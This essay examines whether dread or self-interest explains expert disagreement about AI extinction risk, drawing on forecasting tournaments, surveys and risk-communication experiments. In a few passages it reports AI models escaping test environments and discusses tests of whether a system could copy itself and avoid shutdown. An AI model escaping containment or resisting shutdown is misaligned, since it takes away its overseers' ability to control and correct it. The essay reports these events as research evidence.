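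Harper's comparison shows that people can repeatedly fear extinction without it happening. But some people who feared terrible new weapons in the 1920s lived to see the atomic bomb. Harper asks whether such prophecies helped bring about what they predicted, which would make them harmful but not mistaken.

Status anxiety is also too flexible an explanation. Kumar and colleagues use it to explain why academics deny what AI can do, while Harper uses it to explain why executives and technologists fear that AI will do too much. Both could be right about their own groups. But unless we can predict which way status anxiety will push a person's belief, we can't use it to tell whether they are too worried or not worried enough.

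### Warnings that cost the speaker something

The usual reply to these critics is that many who warn about AI love technology or lose something by speaking out. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he helped train new models. He resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger embarrassed his employer while still working there. This makes it hard to believe that either man was lying for money.

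Coxon's sacrifice was real but limited. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up less than a colleague with years of shares would have, and he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also gained an audience, as his post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). He could not have counted on that, since a similar warning Sharma published seven months earlier got far less attention. Warnings lower a person's standing in some circles and raise it in others. In an interview Qureshi summarises, a guest calls "doomer" the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. But Paul Christiano, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned.

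Hubinger also said that current models pose little risk and that he worries about superintelligence, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. This is evidence against the idea that fear raises all his estimates. But his employer, Anthropic, would also like him to say this, because it sells the current models. He may therefore have spoken in his own interest here, though against it when he gave the 10% estimate.

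Even when someone makes a sacrifice to say something, that is evidence that they believe it, not that it is true. The father who raised his estimate to 30% after reading a story would have given that figure under oath. A sacrifice may also strengthen the belief behind it, as with the campaigner who had left a good job to work on AI safety. Coxon's resignation can't have caused the belief that led him to resign, but it could make the belief harder for him to give up.

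People who are enthusiastic about technology can also exaggerate the danger of AI. Their enthusiasm rules out simple hostility as the cause, but if they overestimate what AI will be able to do, they may overestimate both its benefits and its dangers.

### How past warnings turned out

Some warnings about AI were too strong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer, whom he doesn't name, who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI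 that would rapidly improve itself.

Other statements were too reassuring. Hinton and Bengio thought general AI was decades away until 2023, when both shortened their forecasts. Calo wrote that year that there was "no obvious path" from existing models to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. Three years later, two models reportedly escaped from a test environment, which is far short of defeating every effort at containment but is a step in that direction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, called the extinction thesis a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble had amplified. He was right that nobody had demonstrated a probability of extinction. But the boom was more than a bubble, because within a year AI had made large advances in working alone, hacking and speeding up AI research.

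In these examples, people mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how soon the improvement would harm anyone. This may be because hospitals, laws and customers change more slowly than software. But half a dozen memorable cases can't establish a pattern, because people remember the forecasts that suit their argument.

Predictions of extinction are especially hard to score, partly because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Survival can also reveal little about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within a decade a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here after ten years, the reader should lower the chance that the first was right only from 50% to about 48%, because the first forecaster had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%.

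A fair count would therefore need many smaller forecasts with dates, about things like job losses, cyberattacks and escapes from test environments. Researchers would have to choose the forecasters before knowing the results, and include those who reassured the public as well as those who warned it. They would score forecasts about what AI can do separately from forecasts about the harm it will cause. Christiano warns that people will lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and his warning would count only if someone built it that way. A warning that led people to prevent the harm shouldn't count as a false alarm, though it will often be hard to tell whether the precaution or luck prevented the harm.

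The count would also have to allow for the probability given to each warning. If someone issues 20 separate warnings and gives each a 10% chance of coming true, about two should come true. A critic who listed only the other 18 could make an accurate forecaster look alarmist.

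## How much expert disagreement can motive explain?

Experts who disagree about the danger of AI may want different things to be true, or they may have reached different conclusions about how AI works and where it is heading. Nobody has measured their motives directly, but researchers have studied what experts argue about, which ideas they know, whether long debates change their minds, and how accurate their forecasts have been.

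### What the two sides argue about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately read a summary of each guest's remarks, picked out the conclusions and listed the premises behind each one, including premises the guest seemed to take for granted. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final version.

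This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. When a pair contradicted each other, they used the models to find the clashing premises. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling the others would not remove it.

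| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two columns differ because speakers disagreed disproportionately often about causes and forecasts, and disproportionately seldom about facts and values, relative to how often they used each kind of premise. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, and Yampolskiy in effect replied, in a different episode, that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

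The method seems able to find conflicts of value where they exist. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, value judgments accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because guests differed over what makes a human relationship good. That debate was small, though, and human reviewers checked only how well the models had extracted the arguments.

These results count against the idea that optimists simply care less about extinction than pessimists do, but they are much weaker evidence about motive. Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people give need not be the private reasons that led them to an opinion, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. The engineer who would have to resign if AI were dangerous would give an interviewer a forecast and a causal claim, that faults will show up early and that engineers will fix them, and would not mention that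 she dreads resigning.

Experts disagree most about forecasts and causal claims about future AI, where the evidence is also vaguest. This could be because of motive, which the electric shock experiment suggests can distort beliefs most when evidence is vague, or because vague evidence also leaves the most room for honest people with different prior beliefs to disagree. The pattern therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

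### Experts who don't know the arguments

Some experts may be sceptical because they have never encountered the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of those invited took part. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term.

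Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. But part of the gap probably reflects people's jobs. The published averages imply that only seven safety researchers rated the statement about turning AI off, and that none of them agreed with it. Only about 20 to 26 people in the group knew the term, so the 15% who agreed were three or four people. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, and chance could then explain the rest of the gap.

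Even a reliable gap would not show that ignorance causes scepticism. An astronomer who thinks astrology is worthless has no reason to learn what a "trine" is, so her ignorance of the word follows from her opinion. An AI researcher who expects advanced AI in a hundred years might likewise see no reason to read the literature on controlling it.

Ignorance could also result from information avoidance. A researcher may suspect that the arguments would make it hard to continue her work, and so leave them unread. She never has to find a flaw in them or hold them to a double standard, and she can truthfully say that she hasn't seen the evidence. Bengio's memory of "looking the other way" resembles this, although he had read Russell's book. A survey of what people know can't distinguish avoidance from lack of interest.

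An experiment might show whether dread keeps AI engineers from reading about safety. Researchers could ask engineers how much money they would want to read a 20-minute article on scalable oversight, and how much for an equally technical article on another unfamiliar subject. Someone who finds safety research dull might want more for the first article, but the extra amount should not depend on what she owns. If engineers avoid the subject out of dread, the extra amount should be larger for those whose company shares are worth more for reasons unrelated to their views.

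Field also tried supplying some of the missing arguments. Participants read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk, and rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against ignorance being the whole explanation, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and a few pages can cover only a small part of the literature.

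A sceptic could also use the same survey to argue that the most worried participants fear AI because they don't understand how it works, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than everyone else.

### Eight weeks of debate

If experts disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity were experts on those threats and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of predicting world events. After months of exchanging arguments, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI.

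The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to try to identify what evidence would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks on it in spring 2023. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

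| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

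The concerned group changed its estimates more, but three of the six who lowered theirs cited a development outside the study, the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

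Dread is a poor explanation for much of what the sceptics believed. Unlike Turing's "heads in the sand" objectors, they were nearly certain that AI would surpass people at most intellectual work. Their estimate of a 30% chance of severe harm is hardly comforting either. Most of them had made their names by predicting world events, so they had no career in AI to lose by accepting the danger. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks this has no reason to lower their estimate to escape regulation.

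In the last row of the table, the sceptics put the loss of human dominance centuries after their own deaths. That could reflect wishful thinking, but their starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly would produce the same date. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

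The concerned group's motives are open to suspicion too. Its members were referred by people in the wider effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and paid for the study. Some may have had careers that depended on AI being dangerous. But the organisers chose them because they were worried, so their high estimates can't show that their careers had made them worried.

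The Forecasting Research Institute raised motivated reasoning as one possible reason why so little changed, but didn't test it. Failure to agree is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a paper on decisions that one member of a group can take alone, cites the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people must reach identical probabilities if they began with the same prior beliefs and each side's estimates and rationality are common knowledge. The sceptics and the concerned group began with different prior beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

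Small changes in belief are also common when scientists collaborate with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

By a rough calculation, dread might explain about a third of the gap. Suppose it raised the concerned group's final estimate by 5 percentage points, the largest average effect in the orchard experiments, and lowered the sceptics' by 1.5, about the size of the effect in the shock experiment. Without dread, the estimates would have been 15% and about 1.6%, and the gap would have been about 13 points instead of 20. Assuming that dread pushed the two groups in opposite directions makes its share larger. But the calculation may also understate that share, because predictions about 2100 leave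 more room for bias than the orchard experiments, which showed the answer on the screen.

### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration will not have answers until 2030, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament already do. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

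The same forecasters overestimated green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. If people hope for clean energy and dread capable AI, wishful thinking would produce both this overestimate and their underestimate of AI progress. But a high score on a mathematics test isn't in itself something to dread, and forecasters may have failed to see how much faster software improves than industrial plants.

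The experts' better forecasts of AI don't show that their greater fear of it is justified. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. If strong motives made one side worse at forecasting in general, some correlation should appear, but a bias that affected only forecasts of extinction would not show up in these data.

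The newer *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts and found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. If dread of losing one's career strongly affected beliefs about AI, the forecasts of people who build it should differ from those of people who study its economics. But most of these early questions were about how fast AI would improve and spread, and an engineer may have reasons to want both fast progress and a reputation for caution. The heads of the leading AI companies, however, predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, much earlier than most of the panel expected.

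The panel was too cautious about mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Some forecasters had given low estimates because the rules require a wait of at least two years before anyone receives the prize. They were predicting when the prize would be awarded,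 so they may have underestimated AI less than it appears from their estimates.

Panellists have revised their views as AI has improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, the average expected rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical, moved further, as one would expect if they had been waiting for evidence. The two groups now give similar dates for AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming it arrives this century, the median date is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

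The panel's risk estimates also show how people who expect different rates of AI progress can disagree about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, ignore anything between slow and rapid. One thinks slow progress has an 80% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The other thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance, so his is 8.4%. His estimate is more than twice hers because they expect different rates of progress, and neither has to be influenced by dread.

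Hope doesn't explain the panel's answers very well either. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public's median was 35%. If liking AI made people discount its dangers, the superforecasters should have given the lower figure. These figures describe whole groups, though, so individuals who like AI more could still be more likely to discount its dangers.

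### Explaining a mistake before finding one

In the 1940s, the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so foolish. Lewis named it after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother tells his father that he says so only because he is a man. Ezekiel concludes that refuting arguments is unnecessary.

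Lewis also imagined a man who does his accounts and decides he has a large balance at the bank. Someone has to check the sums to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying the man's psychology can't show it. His hopes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may help to explain the error.

With AI too, we have to judge the estimates against the evidence before we use motive to explain an error. A 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.12% chance can't both be good readings of the evidence. Motive may help explain whichever is further off, but we can't use it to work out which one that is. The engineer who searches for flaws because she dreads resigning may find a real flaw, and a campaigner whose salary depends on the danger may have a sound argument for it.

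People on both sides have motives, which makes it harder to tell how much of the disagreement motive explains. Critics can say that an AI researcher who calls the technology dangerous wants to look important or attract grants, and that one who calls it safe wants to keep his job. Since someone could accuse the researcher of a motive whichever view he took, the accusation is not evidence about who is right.

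By Bayes' rule, learning that someone has a career interest in warning about AI lowers the odds that her warning is sound only if that interest is more common among people whose warnings are unsound. Suppose that 70% of the people who warn with good reason have such an interest, and so do 70% of those who warn without good reason. Learning that one of them has the interest then leaves the odds unchanged. To show that the interest is more common among people whose warnings are unsound, someone would first have to identify the unsound warnings by other means.

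A claim about motive becomes useful when it leads to a prediction that could fail, such as the one about how staff with more valuable shares forecast the results of safety tests. Dread can push a belief either way, so anyone who blames it should say in advance which way they expect it to push.

### When an interest should lower trust

A speaker's known interest matters most when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Suppose an AI company runs a safety test that nobody else can see. An unsafe model fails it 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and a listener starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the company always reported honestly, hearing that the model passed would raise the listener's estimate that it is safe from 50% to 90%.

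Now suppose the company conceals half of its failures by announcing a pass. It would then announce a pass for 95% of safe models (the 90% that really pass, plus half of the 10% that fail) and 55% of unsafe ones. The announcement would raise the chance that the model is safe to only about 63%.

The announcement "it failed" is as informative as before. An unsafe model would lead to it 45% of the time and a safe one 5%. The ratio is still nine to one, so the listener should be 90% sure that the model is unsafe. The same interest makes the company's reassurances weaker evidence without weakening its admissions. If the company also gained from frightening people, as critics who see the warnings as marketing believe, its admissions would have to be discounted too.

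A listener should therefore trust an interested speaker less when the speaker would probably have said the same thing anyway, nobody can check the evidence, and being caught would do the speaker little harm. This distrust should lessen as checking becomes possible. Anthropic had much to gain from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it the next day. Once they had confirmed that the steps were valid, Anthropic's interest was no longer a reason to doubt them.

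Discounting testimony also has a limit. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do it in a year or a year and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists who gave AI a low chance of such a success mostly ignored this claim or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One expert instead cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about those problems.

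OpenAI, a rival of DeepMind, released its solution 20 months after the DeepMind statement. The panellists had good reason to give little weight to a company's optimism about its own work. But if a company would make a claim whether or not it was true, the claim is no evidence either way, and listeners should use the estimate that the other evidence supports, not a lower one.

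## Which ways of communicating reduce the distortion?

A message reduces the distortion only if it brings people's beliefs closer to what their evidence supports. It can make them more worried, or more willing to back a policy, without doing that. The difference matters less for climate change, because scientists agree that people are warming the planet, so a message that convinces a doubter also makes his beliefs more accurate. But nobody knows the right probability for an AI catastrophe, so a message that raises someone's estimate from 5% to 10% could make it more or less accurate.

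Most of the experiments concern climate change, and their typical effect is very small. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants in total. On average, the messages shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a message ended up more convinced than about 53% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.04 and 0.19, so some messages may have no effect or make people slightly less convinced.

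Rode and colleagues found no reliable difference in effect between types of message, or between supporters of different parties. The messages changed belief in climate change more than they changed support for climate policy. Messages designed to create doubt had a larger effect than messages designed to strengthen belief, so these techniques don't necessarily make beliefs more accurate.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages in a single experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective message for belief, which made climate change feel closer to home, raised it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Participants already averaged about 86, which left little room for an increase. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, an analysis of 51,224 people in 60 countries,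 found no reliable difference in how the messages affected the beliefs of liberals and conservatives. If dread of regulation generally made conservatives resist evidence about the climate, the messages should have affected their beliefs less. But the experimenters hadn't designed the messages to remind people of an unwelcome remedy, so the messages did little to provoke that dread.

### Separate the evidence from the remedy

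If an unwelcome remedy makes people doubt a problem, a speaker might do better to describe the problem and leave the remedy out. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues tested part of this idea on 2,453 American adults. Each read an extract from a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each topic, one version described only the dangers, another added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, and a third added a controversial one, such as compulsory annual flu shots for all Americans. Everyone rated Dr Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale.

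| Topic | Change in credibility from adding a mild proposal | Change from adding a controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Chance could easily explain four of these eight differences. The four reliable ones are the loss from compulsory flu shots, both gains for severe weather, and the gain from a mild climate proposal (a tax rebate for solar panels). So the scientist usually lost nothing by recommending something, and sometimes gained. Beall and colleagues suggest that people may want experts to advise them on what to do about a risk as well as warn them of it.

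Controversy alone doesn't explain why the flu shot proposal harmed Dr Wilson. Participants thought the controversial climate proposal was almost as controversial, yet it did him no harm. Beall and colleagues point out that a vaccine requirement applies to every reader, while limits on building near the coast, the controversial proposal for severe weather, would affect few. Readers of the flu shot proposal were also more likely to think that Dr Wilson was promoting his political views, and less likely to think he wanted to inform the public. People can distrust a speaker in this way without dreading anything. If solution aversion were the cause, political ideology should have mattered, but it made little difference to the results.

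An important gap in the experiment is that participants rated the scientist, not the danger. Someone can think Dr Wilson is a zealot and still accept that flu kills people. It is also unclear which of his proposals a halt to AI development most resembles. A halt may seem like a compulsory injection to people who rely on AI every day, and more like a restriction on building on other people's beachfront land to those who never use it.

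A speaker can separate the evidence from the remedy without leaving the remedy out, by stating both so that a listener can reject one and keep the other. Putting the evidence first may also help, because in Little and Nunnari's experiment, the side people had to argue influenced them less if they learned it after reading the information.

### One warning, rewritten

Suppose a campaigner writes: "AI could wipe us out within fifteen years, so governments must halt the development of more powerful systems now." The word "could" fits a probability of 1% or 50%. The word "so" suggests that anyone who accepts the danger must also accept a halt, which gives readers who hate that idea a reason to look for flaws in the claim about danger. The campaigner could instead make three statements.

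A statement about probability might read, "I think there is about a 5% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI in the next fifteen years. Some well-informed people say less than 1%, and others say more than 20%. I would lower my figure if the most capable systems kept obeying shutdown orders in much harder tests."

On severity: "If we did lose control, billions of people could die, although a smaller disaster is also possible."

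A speaker could explain a policy preference by saying, "I favour a halt, despite its drawbacks, because I think the possible loss justifies it. You could accept my 5% estimate and still prefer compulsory safety tests, since a halt would also delay new medicines."

The 5% must be the campaigner's best estimate, without the caution that the flood adviser added to hers. The rewritten version is longer and less stirring, and it gives his opponents a 1% figure to quote. But it lets a reader who thinks a halt would be a disaster say so without denying the danger.

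Nobody appears to have tested a rewriting of this kind on AI. An experimenter could recruit people who oppose a halt and assign them to four groups, one for each combination of wording (original or rewritten) and remedy (a halt or safety standards). The rewriting works if the remedy changes readers' estimates of the danger less than it does with the original wording. If the remedy shifted belief by 0.2 standard deviations with the original wording and not at all with the rewritten one, the experiment would need about 780 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

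### Offer more than one remedy

People who can't stand one remedy may have less reason to deny the problem if they hear of another they can accept. Campbell and Kay's experiments and Kahan's geoengineering study both suggest that the remedy proposed affects how people receive evidence, but each participant heard about only one remedy at a time. A list might work better than a single proposal, because a libertarian and a trade unionist could each find a remedy they accept. It might also fail if listeners focus on the item they hate most.

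Acceptable remedies are easy to find for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI over either an outright ban or no restrictions. But the poll measured which policies people wanted, so it doesn't show that hearing about a popular policy makes anyone's estimate of the danger more accurate.

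The focus groups that Engagious ran last summer have the same limitation. The message that worked best with both conservatives and liberals began with existing problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only after that turned to future catastrophe. The message was meant to win support for guardrails. It may have worked because people found the guardrails acceptable, because the escape was good evidence, or because people who already agree with a speaker about data centres are more likely to believe what he says next. Only persuasion through good evidence would clearly make beliefs more accurate.

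### Give people something they can do

Health campaigners have long argued about whether to frighten people. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains a model, proposed by the communication scholar Kim Witte, that predicts when fear will work. In this model, people who feel seriously threatened consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling themselves that the threat is small.

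This is close to what Akerlof and Dickens said about dangerous jobs, and it suggests that frightening people is a poor way to communicate about AI. A person can protect herself from a virus in ten minutes, but she can do little about a loss of control over AI except vote, write to a politician or change jobs.

The evidence for the model is mixed. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. That is more than three times the average effect of a climate message. A later meta-analysis of effects on behaviour found that frightening messages worked no better when they also told people they were able to act. Rode and colleagues describe the results of fear-based messages about the environment as mixed.

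The best-known evidence that fear can backfire comes from a 2011 paper by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. *Apocalypse Soon?* argues that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming. In one of its two experiments, 45 people unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest were given sentences with the opposite message, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism about climate change when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did. Feinberg and Willer concluded that fear can backfire "especially when not coupled with a clear solution", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's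 *Global warming warnings can backfire*.

The 2011 result is too weak to support advice to campaigners. An experiment that divides 45 people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 standard deviations, ten times the average for climate messages. The original researchers have acknowledged the problem. In 2021 both joined a plan for new experiments with 6,860 people, and *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier studies as underpowered.

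The 63-country experiment is a much better guide, because thousands of people read its "doom and gloom" message. The message didn't lower average belief in climate change. It increased willingness to share information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. However, it reduced support for climate policy among people who started with low or moderate belief. Frightening messages may therefore spread well among people who already agree but put off the people campaigners most want to reach. The message also led people to do less of a dull task that paid for planting trees, but Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that the messages with this effect also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of patience.

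Witte's model fits the evidence on AI somewhat better. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's perception of the risk the most. A hopeful message raised it less but increased support for regulation the most, partly by convincing people that regulation would work. Fear had its clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. Neither these results nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines suggest that frightened readers responded by denying the risk.

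Hope also helps get people to act on climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages meant to encourage people to campaign, donate and put pressure on politicians. The most consistently effective message told people that collective action had worked before and could work again, and that taking part would feel good, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). This is useful to organisers, but people can join a march without changing what they believe.

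### Appeal to the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for the same conclusion from the listener's own values. An environmentalist might tell conservatives that protecting the land is patriotic. If people resist a claim because they associate it with the other side, reframing should make it less threatening.

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, the marketing researchers Castelo and Ward (2021) tried to make conservatives more comfortable with AI by changing the moral argument for it. Their earlier surveys found that conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in driverless cars and AI diagnosis, but not in AI that recommends music. They then asked 400 Americans to read one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One appealed to fairness, because AI would give more people access to good care. The other appealed to purity, a value that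 psychologists associate with conservatives, because AI would reduce the number of infected and diseased people.

Conservatives found neither argument more persuasive. Liberals found the purity argument less persuasive, with support averaging 7.1 after reading it and 7.9 after reading the fairness argument. Castelo and Ward tried again with 200 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and loyalty. Average support was 6.23 after the conservative argument and 6.26 after the liberal one, and perceived risk didn't change either. The 188 people left after exclusions were too few to detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not one of the usual size for climate messages.

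The politics of AI have changed since those surveys. By 2026, YouGov found that liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. A communicator who learned in 2021 that conservatives were more afraid of AI might now mistakenly focus on reassuring conservatives.

Moral reframing has also done badly in recent replications on the environment. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a page in a database of replications, reports that in 2026 Voit and colleagues failed to reproduce one of the leading studies. Appeals to conservative values did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together. Another large preregistered study found the same with messages about loyalty and similar values.

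The failures may come from guessing people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) matched climate messages to the value each participant ranked highest, and reported that reframing works when communicators don't make incorrect assumptions. A friend or a doctor can find out what someone values, but a newspaper can't for every reader. Even a perfect match is of limited use here, because an appeal to patriotism gives someone a reason to care about AI risk but no information about how large that risk is.

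### Reduce the threat to self-esteem

In self-affirmation, people write for a few minutes about something that matters to them, such as their family or their faith, before they read unwelcome evidence. The psychologist Claude Steele's theory is that people defend a belief partly to protect their sense of being good and competent, so being wrong threatens them less if they have just been reminded of another source of self-respect. The engineer who would have to resign if AI were dangerous might write about being a good mother and then look more calmly at a worrying test result.

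Self-affirmation has some support in medicine, where the threat is often personal. In 2015, Epton and colleagues combined studies of health messages and found that self-affirmation increased acceptance of the messages by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. However, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues pooled experiments from several research teams in 2022 and reported that self-affirmation consistently had little effect on political attitudes and factual beliefs.

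A public debate about AI looks more like politics, so self-affirmation probably won't help much there. An engineer reading evidence against her own work may be more like a smoker reading about cancer. Researchers could test self-affirmation on AI staff by having them forecast safety test results, and should include people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous. If self-affirmation reduces defensiveness, it should also make a campaigner who left a good job more willing to accept a reassuring result.

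### What has changed beliefs about AI

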